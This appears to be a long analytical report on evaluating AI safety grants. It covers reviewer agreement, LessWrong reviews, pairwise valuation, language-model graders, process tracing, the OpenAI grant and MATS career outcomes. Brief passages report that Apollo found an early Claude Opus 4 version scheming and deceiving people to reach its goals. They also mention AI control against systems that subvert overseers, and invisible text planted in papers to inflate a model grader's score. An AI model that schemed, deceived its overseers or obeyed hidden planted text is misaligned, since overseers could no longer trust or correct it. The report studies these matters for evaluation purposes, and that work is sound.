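The number of readers a funder needs depends on how much the readers agree. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) examined 1994 applications for Swedish medical fellowships, and its figures imply a correlation of about 0.59 between reviewers. Agreement can be much lower. In a test for *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), paid participants with graduate training judged which of two AI-written research reports was better. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If their judgements follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

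If r is the correlation between two readers, the average score of k readers has a reliability of:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the correlation to expect between the averages of two panels of the same size. To reach 0.8, a funder needs three readers if r is 0.59 and twelve if r is 0.25. Most of the MIRI papers had four readers, which gives 0.85 at the higher r and 0.57 at the lower. The 0.25 is a rough figure from only ten pairs of reports, but r for unconventional alignment research may well be closer to it than to the figure for the Swedish applications. Even a reliable panel can be wrong if its members share the same mistaken view.

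### The LessWrong review

Every year LessWrong asks its users to look back at posts from an earlier year, after the initial excitement has passed. A post needs at least two preliminary votes from users to advance. Anyone can then write reviews for four weeks, and posts with at least one review go to a final vote. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, users nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts from 2024. Of these, 196 received a review and a positive score, and 363 people voted.

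Each voter has a limited budget of points, and strong votes cost disproportionately more. In the first review, which covered 2018, voters had 500 points each. The first unit of strength on a post cost one point, the second cost two, and so on:

cost of a vote of strength n = 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Under the voting rule, a strong vote uses up so many points that people have an incentive to spread their votes according to how much they value each post. Readers noticed in *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results* that one user had used 465 points on a single vote of −30.

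Voters also have an incentive to vote down posts they have no opinion about. A voter who gives nine of fifty posts a strength of 10 and the other 41 a 0 uses 495 points. Giving those nine a 9 and the other 41 a −1 keeps the gaps between the posts the same but uses only 446. Few people seem to have done this in the first review, since about 71% of votes were neutral, but a mild negative vote may still be only a way to save points.

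The final score also depends on who votes. Since the review of 2023's posts, LessWrong has weighted each vote by the voter's karma, a score users earn when others vote for what they write. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* explains that most long-term users' votes count about eight or nine times as much as the minimum, and a few users' votes count 14 times as much. The review therefore measures the opinion of a few hundred regular readers and gives the most weight to those whose writing other regular readers already like.

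Their interests differ from a safety funder's. A post on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the people overseeing them, came first among the 2023 posts. A post on steering a language model through its activations, the technique behind the LTFF's $40,000 publication grant, came 18th. A guide to interior decorating came 27th, while Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, which an LTFF manager rated highly, came 74th. Early in 2023, someone posted on LessWrong asking users to help work out what a proper review of alignment research would look like.

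Votes can also reflect personal feelings about an author. In the 2018 review, one post scored about −140, and a participant in the discussion thought this was mainly because people didn't want its author in a "best of" book. The same participant worried that the vote had ranked posts partly by prestige.

A post's karma is available within days, but a funder who used it instead of the review would miss much of what the review measures. Karma accounted for only about 13% to 18% of the variation in votes in the 2018 review. The correlation between karma and votes was 0.355, or 0.425 without the post that scored −140. The correlation would probably be stronger if it included posts that were never nominated, but part of it may exist only because people read popular posts more often and vote for what they have read.

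The Effective Altruism Forum ran a similar exercise covering a decade of posts. *Karma Police* compared the top 150 posts in that review with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. That figure is rough because more than half of the review's 150 posts were missing from the karma list, and the analysis gave them all an arbitrary rank of 1,000. A funder who looked only at high-karma posts would have missed most of the work that readers later valued.

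The review is free for a funder to use, and a high ranking in it is good evidence that a post stayed useful to the site's readers. A funder can learn very little from a post's absence, because users did not nominate about 86% of the posts from 2024.

### Comparing works in pairs

Many people will say that one report was worth ten times as much as another, though few can put a number on the value of a single blog post. *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* traces such comparisons to a 1927 paper by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. An evaluator collects many of them and looks for the set of values that fits them best.

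Take a blog post, a dataset and a report. A judge thinks the dataset is worth 3 times the post, the report 4 times the dataset, and the report 96 times the post. Her first two answers imply that the report is worth 12 posts, so her answers disagree by a factor of 8. The evaluator chooses the values v that minimise:

sum over all judgements of (log v₁ − log v₂ − log k)²

Here k is how many times as valuable the judge considered the first work as the second. With logarithms, an answer that is twice too high counts as the same size of error as one that is twice too low. The best fit shares the disagreement equally by changing each answer by a factor of 2, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8:

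| Comparison | Judge's answer | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset ÷ post | 3 | 6 |
| Report ÷ dataset | 4 | 8 |
| Report ÷ post | 96 | 48 |

If the post is worth 1, the dataset is worth 6 and the report 48. *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* develops a statistical method for this kind of fit. The size of the correction also shows how far to trust the judge.

Sempere has tried the approach twice, and the judges found it harder than it sounds. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, six researchers spent one to two hours each comparing 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. His app sorts the works as it goes, so it needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons. The researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders, but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one work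 was than another. One researcher valued the top work at about 100,000 times the bottom one, and another at about four trillion times. Individuals also contradicted themselves. One researcher's step-by-step answers implied that one work was worth 400 times another, but he put it at 33 times when he compared the two directly.

In the second experiment, reported in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the counterfactual impact of nine grants. Most of them used two methods, the app and a form that compared each grant with a reference grant. For five of the grants, a researcher's two 90% intervals for the same grant did not overlap in nine of 25 cases, which should rarely happen if the intervals are well calibrated.

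After an hour's discussion, the researchers' estimates mostly overlapped. That is only mildly encouraging, because one researcher's interval for the grant to Oxford's AI governance group ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost anything. People also tend to converge when they talk, whether or not they have learned anything. Many of the researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant. One attributed 71% to the Oxford grant, which cost about $430,000, and others saw several grants as close to worthless.

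A commenter on the first experiment said he had very little intuition for the value of research he hadn't thought about deeply, because most of the value depends on whether a few specific things happened, such as a funder changing its mind after reading a report. If he is right, quick comparisons between strangers' projects are mostly guesses. It would be better for judges to use the comparisons to find their largest disagreements, then look up the facts behind them.

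Unclear definitions also make it hard to compare outcomes. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked people with experience in AI alignment to compare various goods with one extra researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The median value of a researcher across the 50 valid responses was $125,000, but the answers varied widely. Readers disagreed about what improving US AI policy by "5 percentage points" would mean, and one said that any clarification would change his answer wildly.

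The method takes little time, though. Sempere estimated that the second experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, including everyone's time, and that one full-time worker could cover all the grants made in the effective altruism community each year. He recommends slower methods for important decisions.

### Finding out who used the work

An evaluator can also look for people who used the research. LessWrong records when one post links to another, and has published a ranking of posts by how many of these links they received. Links have some of the same faults as citations, since people also link to posts they think are wrong. But an evaluator can read the linking posts in an hour or so and separate those that build on the work from those that only mention it.

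Sempere's first experiment is a good example because its later use is easy to document. Six later posts link to it, as do two comments from March 2026. He used the same app in his own study of the 2018 grants, and *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, by another writer, develops a statistical model for this type of data. This is clear evidence that a few people found the post useful, but some of the use was his own, and none of the links shows that a funder used the method to make a grant. One reader found that the link to the original app had stopped working.

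The evaluator can look for projects that run a grant's code and papers that report results on its datasets. A mention of a method in a company's system card or a government institute's report is stronger evidence, though the company might have adopted something similar anyway.

Evidence that people used a post is convincing, but a lack of such evidence proves little, because a researcher may drop a bad plan after reading a post and never mention it. Work by well-connected authors also gets more links. As with citations, the fairest comparison is between posts of the same age and subject.

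### Having language models do the reading

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models can grade research as well as experts, and the results depended heavily on the model and the task. On the Swedish fellowship applications, the models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.22 with the experts' average score. The best model reached 0.33, a little over half the correlation between two reviewers. The models were medium-sized, and the dataset was old and small.

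Klotzbücher and colleagues got a better result with GPT-5 Pro. They gave it 60 papers that the Unjournal's experts had evaluated, along with the same instructions, in a single prompt. Its rankings of overall quality agreed with an expert's about as well as two experts agreed with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science*, a model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other, though the 95% interval was 54% to 80%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts in 75% of cases, but Claude Sonnet 4 matched it in only 50%, no better than chance. A funder would need to test its chosen model against experts before relying on it.

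A language model that agrees with experts may still not be evaluating the research. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and Karlstrøm, 2026) compared three models' scores with a university department's own ratings of 58 published articles. The scores correlated moderately with the ratings, even when the models saw only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing the quality, and found their reports less insightful than the experts'. Guessing from topic and style may work for ordinary journal articles, but it is likely to fail for a strange idea in a rough forum post.

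The models also tend to give everything similar scores, usually high ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that human reviewers gave ICLR 2026 conference submissions an average of 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The three models averaged between 6.8 and 7.9, with standard deviations of 1.0 or less. Scores this close together will not help a hits-based funder pick out the few outstanding works. Asking the models to rank works against each other may help more.

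Grantees could also learn to write in ways that a model scores highly. Klotzbücher and colleagues cite a simulation in which invisible text in a paper raised its score. But one open-source tool produces detailed critiques for about $4 a paper, so a funder could have every post checked for errors and pass any that look serious to a human. In December 2025, *Announcing RoastMyPost* described a tool aimed at forum writing. Nobody seems to have tested such a tool against expert ratings of alignment posts. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

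### A $30,000 stipend and a $3 million programme

If a funder spends 1% of a grant on judging the results, it has $300 for a $30,000 stipend and $30,000 for a $3 million programme. At $100 an hour, that pays for three hours of review for the stipend and 300 hours for the programme.

| Method | Approximate cost | Share of $30,000 | Share of $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel on the scale of the MIRI review | $29,000 | 97% | 1% |
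| Three experts reading one post for two hours each | $600 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Pairwise comparison, per grant | $260–490 | 0.9–1.6% | about 0.01% |
| One hour checking who used a post | $100 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| Language model, per paper | $4 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

For a single stipend, the funder can spend an hour looking for signs that others have used the work and pay one expert to spend two hours reading the grantee's best post. One expert's opinion is too noisy to show whether the grant succeeded, but it is enough to help decide whether to renew it.

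The $3 million programme deserves an expert panel. The funder could choose 20 works at random and let the grantee add its five best. If three experts each spend three hours on every work, the reviews take 225 hours, which leaves 75 for organising them. The random sample shows the usual standard of the work, which the grantee's own selection would not. The grantee's choices matter because a random sample of 20 has an 80% chance of missing the best work if only one of the 100 is outstanding.

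A fund that has paid for a hundred $30,000 stipends has spent $3 million and can evaluate them together. It could spend an hour checking who used the work from each stipend, then send the work from 20 of them to a panel of three. Ten should be those that looked best in the quick check, and the other ten should be chosen at random from the rest. If the panel finds excellent work among the random ten, the quick check is missing good research.

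## How can influence on AI companies and governments be traced, and was it good?

An expert panel can judge whether a report on deceptive AI models is sound, but not whether a company changed anything after reading it. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, too few for comparisons between large groups, so an evaluator has to work out what happened in each case, as an accident investigator does.

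### Testing a chain of causes

Process tracing is a method from political science for testing whether one event led to another. The evaluator writes down each step that should connect the grant to the changed practice, and the evidence that step would have left. She then looks for that evidence, and does the same for other explanations of the change.

Suppose a funder pays a small group to design tests of whether AI models can help people make weapons, and a company later starts running such tests before every release. If the grant was responsible, someone at the company must have learned of the group's tests and proposed a rule requiring such testing, and managers must have approved it. The group's designs should predate the rule, and early drafts of the rule might contain the group's wording. If a regulator had demanded the tests instead, the company's lawyers would have written about it.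 If the company's own researchers had the idea, their notes should predate any contact with the group.

If the company adopted its rule before the group began work, the grant cannot have caused it, but a rule adopted afterwards proves very little. Political scientists call this kind of check a hoop test, because a claim must pass it to remain plausible. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would almost prove the claim, such as an internal email in which a manager credits the group's report, but the claim could be true even if nobody wrote such an email.

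Bayes' rule puts numbers on this:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Suppose the evaluator starts out 30% confident that the group's work led to the rule. With some invented figures, her confidence would change like this:

| What she finds | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New confidence |
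|---|---|---|---|
| The company publicly thanks the group | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| An internal email credits the group | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| A full search of the emails finds no such credit | 60% | 98% | 21% |
| The company refuses to open its emails | 95% | 95% | 30% |

A public thank-you is weaker evidence than the email because companies also thank outsiders out of politeness. A refusal shouldn't change her estimate, since a company would probably refuse in either case. She can combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios, but only if they are independent. For example, a thank-you note and an interview with the manager who wrote it are nearly one piece of evidence.

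Long chains of influence need strong evidence at every step. If a chain has five steps and an evaluator is 80% sure of each, independently of the others, she should be only about 33% sure of the whole chain.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed around 2000, uses similar evidence to answer the more modest question of whether the grant made a real difference alongside everything else that was going on. The evaluator sets out how the grant was supposed to work and what that assumed, gathers the existing evidence, and writes an account of the grant's contribution. She then looks for the weakest parts of the account, ideally by showing it to sceptics, collects more evidence on those parts, and revises it. This suits general-support grants, where no single document will connect the money to a decision. But the method doesn't measure the size of the contribution,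 and an evaluator who wants to find a contribution usually can, so the conclusions are only as reliable as the search for other explanations.

### Case studies on a national scale

The UK judges its universities partly by tracing the influence of their research. The Research Excellence Framework, which also grades academic papers, asks each department for a few case studies of research that changed something outside academia. In four or five pages, the department describes the research, the change and the connection between them, and lists sources that can corroborate the account, such as official reports or letters from organisations that used the work. Panels of academics and outside users grade each case study, up to four stars, on its reach (how widely people felt the effect) and its significance (how much difference it made). Impact made up 20% of a department's result in 2014 and 25%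 in 2021. The results help decide who gets about £2 billion of research money a year.

RAND Europe estimated that universities spent £55 million preparing their 2014 impact submissions, which included 6,975 case studies. A typical case study took about 30 days of work and cost £7,500, or roughly $10,000. That would be too much for an AI safety funder to spend evaluating a $70,000 stipend, but it would be about 0.03% of a $30 million grant.

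Critics point out that departments choose which cases to submit, so the exercise shows only what their best work achieved. The grades also bunch at the top, with 84% of impact submissions earning three or four stars in 2014. Researchers who compared high- and low-scoring case studies found that the high-scoring ones were easier to read and stated causal connections more explicitly. The difference may partly reflect better evidence, but it suggests that good writing can raise a score.

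Gemma Derrick and several colleagues raised a different objection in 2018, that the British framework has no way to score harmful impact, which they named "grimpact". The discredited 1998 paper that linked the MMR vaccine to autism, for example, had enormous reach and significance. An AI safety funder that copied the framework's criteria would have the same problem, and people in this field seriously disagree about whether some of the largest effects were good.

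Two features of the British system are worth copying. Its definition of impact includes preventing harm, so a department can claim credit for helping to stop a bad policy. Departments can also submit confidential case studies, which the panels read but do not publish. A funder could let AI companies submit confidential case studies too.

### From a stipend to a warning about a model

An evaluator can trace a small grant to a company's safety testing by following Marius Hobbhahn's career. Apollo, the organisation he founded, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It found that the model often schemed and deceived people when that would help it reach its goal, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. In May 2025 Anthropic released a later version, in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. It also published Apollo's advice and a system card reporting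 its own tests of the model.

Hobbhahn described the earlier links to Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

| Link | What documents can show | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| An LTFF grant moved Hobbhahn into safety research | The grant and its date | That it settled his doubts about money and a stable career |
| MATS led him to found Apollo | He took part in early 2023 and founded Apollo afterwards | That Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS" |
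| Philanthropists paid for Apollo's start | Funders' grant records | That this money allowed him to try |
| Apollo warned Anthropic about the model | Anthropic's system card | Little |
| The warning changed what Anthropic did | The released model differed from the one Apollo tested | Whether Anthropic would have made the same changes anyway |
| The change made catastrophe less likely | Nothing | Everyone's opinion |

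The best-documented link is in the middle of the chain. Hobbhahn's account of the earlier links is more useful than a survey percentage because it includes details someone could check. He says he had time at MATS to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and that he found Apollo's first staff there. MATS's participant lists and dated drafts of the agenda could confirm this, but they could not show whether he would have founded a similar organisation a year later without MATS. Bergal's team funds MATS, and she says she partly cherry-picked the people she asked.

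Anthropic reported that its own tests of the early version had shown much the same thing as Apollo's. If so, Apollo's warning may have changed little in that release, because the company already knew about the problem. It may still have made managers take the problem more seriously, or led Anthropic to disclose more. An evaluator would need to ask Anthropic's staff when they first saw the behaviour, and whether anyone delayed a decision until Apollo reported.

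Outside groups have also influenced companies' written policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which named levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards the company would need before its models reached them. In the announcement, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals (later METR) for its help with tests of autonomous abilities and credited the group's framework with inspiring the policy. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given general support to ARC Evals' parent organisation the year before. Within eight months of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks.

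This is good evidence that the group influenced Anthropic, because the thanks are for a particular contribution. The evidence is weaker for the other two companies. The British government had asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and that pressure might have produced similar documents without any grant. An evaluator can compare the texts. Both later frameworks set thresholds for models acting autonomously, the group's specialty, which a general corporate safety policy might well have left out. But staff at these companies knew the same researchers and had discussed the same dangers, so the overlap doesn't prove that the group influenced them.

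Influence on a policy also does not show that the policy later had any effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter level of safeguards for the first time, alongside Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. ARC Evals had specialised in tests of autonomy, so its contribution to those safeguards would be the idea of setting thresholds, which Anthropic's own staff might also have thought of.

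### Why the evidence is hard to get

Evaluators who test unreleased models usually work under confidentiality agreements, so they may be unable to describe the cases where their work had the most effect. If a company cancels a release after an outside warning, the public may never learn of the warning or the cancellation. An outsider who counts only published cases will therefore underestimate the effect of this work by an unknown amount.

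Several groups may also claim credit for the same decision. If Apollo, METR, a government institute and the company's own safety team all warned about a model that the company then delayed, each can list the delay among its achievements. The credit-sharing rules described earlier work only after someone has established who told the company what, and when.

A company under pressure from regulators has reason to advertise how closely it listens to outside experts, but also to claim that its own staff would have found every problem, since that makes it look competent. Grantees depend on companies for access to models and on funders for money, so they have reason to avoid embarrassing the companies and to impress the funders. Interviews with companies or grantees are therefore weaker evidence than documents written before anyone knew an evaluation was coming.

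Funders can make influence easier to trace, with little effort, by asking each grantee to keep a dated list of the companies and officials it advised, what it recommended, and what each company or official had planned to do beforehand. A reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement could then ask the companies about a few of these claims and report only how many they confirmed. Former employees may speak more freely, though some will have signed confidentiality agreements too.

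Influence on governments often leaves more public evidence than influence on companies. In Britain, ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, governments in many countries publish responses to consultations, and anyone can compare successive drafts of a bill. If a grantee proposed an unusual definition and the next draft contains it word for word, that is strong evidence of the grantee's influence, unless several groups submitted the same text. But a private conversation that stopped a minister from making a mistake may leave no trace.

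### The OpenAI grant

A funder could trace every step of a grant's influence and still not know whether the grant did good. The best-known example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, described in *OpenAI General Support* (2017) and paid as $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory that spent most of its effort on making AI more capable. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other member.

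Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought powerful AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations working only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about AI research and build relationships with leading researchers. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement.

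Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else from the deal, namely recognition as a serious AI safety organisation. If he was right, the grant could have helped OpenAI recruit people and win trust, and an evaluator who looked only at OpenAI's accounts would miss this.

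Unusually, Open Philanthropy wrote down in advance how it would judge its partnership with OpenAI. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities or Open Philanthropy's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still a leading lab, and whether the two organisations' leaders still agreed about the risks. It planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, but does not appear to have published any.

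OpenAI clearly remained a leading laboratory, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to value a seat on its board. But people who think OpenAI has made the world more dangerous would consider any help it got from the grant more harmful for the same reason. The question about agreement is harder to answer, but several people Open Philanthropy trusted most at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, left to found Anthropic around the end of 2020, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

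There is little public evidence on whether the partnership changed what OpenAI did. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, an EA Forum discussion, someone who had reread messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. This person was unsure what could legally be shared, and said that one board member's influence is generally hard to establish. They gave no example of a decision that changed because Karnofsky was on the board.

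Most of the witnesses also had personal ties to each other, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the public explanation of the grant before publication. None of this suggests anyone was dishonest, but it means later evaluators should give more weight to board minutes and dated emails than to people's memories.

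### How much the money mattered

The claim that the grant helped create OpenAI fails a hoop test, because OpenAI was founded in 2015 and the grant came in 2017. The person who reread the messages put the chance that OpenAI needed the grant to start at effectively 0%. The grant could still have helped OpenAI survive or move faster.

Another participant in the discussion thought it might have, and compared research at the frontier of AI to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract much more money. A laboratory with no other funds would get 30 draws from the grant and have a 26% chance of at least one such result. If it could already afford 100 draws, the extra 30 would raise its chance by about 10 percentage points, and if it could afford 1,000, they would add almost nothing.

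A former board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, rejected the analogy, saying that investors had kept funding Vicarious because they liked its story and saw modest progress, without any spectacular result. The board member added that OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion, which it could have drawn on. But most of that money never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On those figures, the grant was over a fifth of everything the nonprofit raised, which puts OpenAI much closer to the case with 100 draws than to the one with 1,000. However, the 1% is invented, and the other donors might have given more if OpenAI had run short.

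The money may also have slowed OpenAI's commercial turn. The person who spoke to Karnofsky thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit company sooner than it did in 2019. So even the direction of the money's effect on OpenAI is uncertain, and the effect was probably modest either way. Karnofsky's influence and OpenAI's reputation probably matter more to whether the grant did good, but the published evidence on both is much poorer.

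### Whose costs and whose benefits

Critics also question field-building as a whole. In the comments on Bergal's post, one participant wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely, founded as a result of efforts to get people working on existential risk. The participant argued that field-building has probably been strongly net negative so far if those companies are counted, but said it was not clear that they should be. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a contributor also thinks that the movement played a substantial part in founding all three companies and greatly affected how soon powerful AI will arrive, but is quite uncertain whether the world would be better without those companies.

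The evidence of influence differs for each company. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by the organisation that later became MIRI. OpenAI's founders spoke of safety from the start, but they also had rich backers and strong commercial reasons to build AI. The link is clearest for Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Jaan Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. These two men, who are behind most philanthropic spending on AI safety, therefore had a financial interest in Anthropic, which is another reason for someone other than their funds to judge this question.

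Evidence that the movement helped to found these companies would not show how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of them. Google and Facebook were already hiring the best AI researchers by 2014, and someone else might have built large language models a year or two later. Critics are arguing about that year or two, which nobody can trace through documents.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the critics' conclusion was plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts harms so broadly has to count benefits just as broadly. The same movement, he said, had produced people with a long public record of worrying about these dangers for altruistic reasons, and others now turn to them for advice. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the three companies. Another commenter, probably Bergal, agreed. This commenter did not think a world without the movement would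 have gained much time to prepare, and thought it would have faced the same risks with less awareness of them.

Habryka is right that harms and benefits should be counted by the same standard. It would be wrong to blame a university reading group for the founding of OpenAI while crediting it only with the careers of its own members. But a consistent standard does not show whether the harms or the benefits were larger, and neither side offered an estimate. The reply that was probably Bergal's also argued that AI now attracts so much money and talent for other reasons that today's programmes can hardly speed it up. That is a fair defence of a grant made in 2026, but a weaker defence of one made in 2012, when few investors took human-level AI seriously.

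Habryka complained that some field-building undoes the good that other field-building does. He looks at whether a programme mostly sends people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. He said he was fairly confident that he could predict which kinds of programme would turn out badly, and was willing to record his predictions. A funder could ask Habryka, Bergal and a few others to each sort 30 programmes into good and bad bets today, with reasons. In 2029, an evaluator could count how many of each programme's alumni had joined capabilities teams and how many had founded safety organisations. The forecasters would still disagree about the value of some of those outcomes, but they would learn whose predictions were accurate.

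### Eight safety jobs for each capabilities job

Kidd (2023), the director of MATS, wrote in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that the worry about training programmes feeding capabilities work is real and important. According to a reply in the comments on Bergal's post that appears to be Kidd's, about eight MATS alumni work in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role.

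Whether that is good depends on how much harm a capabilities job does compared with the good a safety job does. Another commenter suggested imagining 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each side, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one, which looks like an improvement.

A simple model shows when this reasoning works. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a total of W years of work. If there are C of them, it arrives after W ÷ C years. By then S safety researchers will have done this much:

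safety work done in time = S × W ÷ C

With W at 100,000, the original researchers have ten years and do 10,000 years of safety work. After the programme adds its 1,000 people, the larger group has 9.5 years but does about 14,300 years of safety work. Adding people helps whenever safety research grows by a larger percentage than capabilities research. If there are initially ten times as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, one extra safety researcher makes up for ten extra capabilities researchers. Kidd, who appears to have written the reply, thinks the true figure is closer to 100 but allows that 10 is possible.

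Other people weigh the two very differently. Let w be the harm of one capabilities job, where the good of one safety job is 1. For every nine placements at MATS's ratio, the net good is 8 − w, which is positive as long as w is below 8. Now suppose a critic thinks that x of the eight safety jobs do as much harm as a capabilities job. The net good becomes:

(8 − x) − w × (1 + x)

This reaches zero when x = (8 − w) ÷ (1 + w).

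| Harm of a capabilities job (w) | Net good of nine placements if no job is reclassified | Share of "safety" jobs a critic must reclassify to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (one safety job offsets 100) | 7.99 | 99% |
| 0.1 (one safety job offsets 10) | 7.9 | 90% |
| 1 | 7 | 44% |
| 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 10% |
| 8 | 0 | 0% |

MATS therefore looks good under most weightings if one accepts its description of the jobs. That description matters much more if a capabilities job does at least as much harm as a safety job does good, because many of the safety jobs are at the companies that build the most advanced models. The share in MATS's 2025 survey was 81%, which is doubtful. But even if the true share were half, someone who set w at 1 and counted every job at these companies as harmful would conclude that the programme did more harm than good.

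One commenter on Bergal's post said it would be a plus if recent recruitment efforts produced few new employees for AI companies. Bergal's own list of successes includes Gabriel Wu, who came through a student safety group at Harvard and an internship programme at Redwood and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Bergal and this commenter could agree on every fact about his career and still disagree about whether it counts as a success or a harm.

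In the model above, a safety researcher's job can do good on balance even if the work also makes AI more capable. Someone who adds as much to capabilities as an ordinary capabilities researcher, and as much to safety as an ordinary safety researcher, still does good overall because there are so few safety researchers. To count the job as harmful, a critic has to argue that the work adds little or nothing to safety. One commenter argued that techniques that make today's models behave well also make them easier to build on and sell, but may not work on systems much more capable than people, in which case most of their effect could be harmful. The commenter had once held an extreme version of this view but no longer did.

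The field may also lose a critic when someone takes a job at an AI company. *What just happened* argues that people who took a pragmatic approach to alignment almost never objected when others misused their arguments about how to make AI go well, and that the community hardly criticised AI companies until recently. A count of job placements would not show whether employees held back criticism.

The ratio is also uncertain. MATS's 2024 survey implies about 56 to 1, but only one of its 72 respondents worked on capabilities. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni who chose the capabilities category, two of whom answered too late to be included in the statistics. One of the three described working on startups to improve AI safety, which many people would not call capabilities work. Another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which clearly is capabilities work. Clay's LinkedIn dataset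 implies about 17 to 1. The three figures probably differ because of who responded, when they responded, and where each source drew the line between safety and capabilities.

Ratios of safety jobs to capabilities jobs also count everyone's jobs, while a funder wants to count only the jobs that the programme caused. Suppose MATS caused a fifth of the safety placements and half of the capabilities placements. Eight safety jobs then count as 1.6 and one capabilities job as 0.5, so a ratio of 8 to 1 falls to about 3 to 1. The ratio could as easily rise, because someone who joins a pretraining team after MATS may have been heading there anyway, while others would have taken capabilities jobs if MATS had not drawn them into safety.

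Headcounts cannot settle the argument over the three companies, because they count everyone equally. Suppose a programme places 800 people in safety jobs that do an average of one unit of good each, and 100 in capabilities jobs that do an average of one unit of harm each. The net benefit is 700 units. If one of the 900 founds a company that speeds up dangerous AI as much as 1,000 ordinary capabilities researchers would, the total falls to about −300, while the reported ratio of safety to capabilities jobs hardly changes. A founder like Hobbhahn could do just as much good. A funder that wanted to know whether its field-building had done more good than harm would learn more from tracing the dozen most influential people it has supported, including any it regrets supporting, than from refining the ratio.

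## Can the results be put into a single figure per dollar?

To choose between a training camp and a research prize, a funder needs to know how much each achieves per dollar in a unit that suits both, which tracing careers one at a time can't provide. Arb Research has estimated what it costs to add one researcher to the field, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has estimated how many years of research a programme adds. Coefficient Giving has gone further and put a dollar value on the social benefit of its careers grants, most of which reach beyond AI safety.

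### What one more researcher costs

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project. Its organisers commissioned Arb's 2024 assessment, which combined a survey with the online search for 101 former participants. Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. The calculation is a single division:

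cost per added researcher = cost of the camp ÷ (participants × share who became researchers because of it)

Arb's range fits a cost of $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, since $1,200 ÷ 10% is $12,000 and $1,500 ÷ 5% is $30,000. A more pessimistic estimate, based on a $300,000 camp for 100 people and the 5% share, is $300,000 ÷ (5% × 100), or $60,000.

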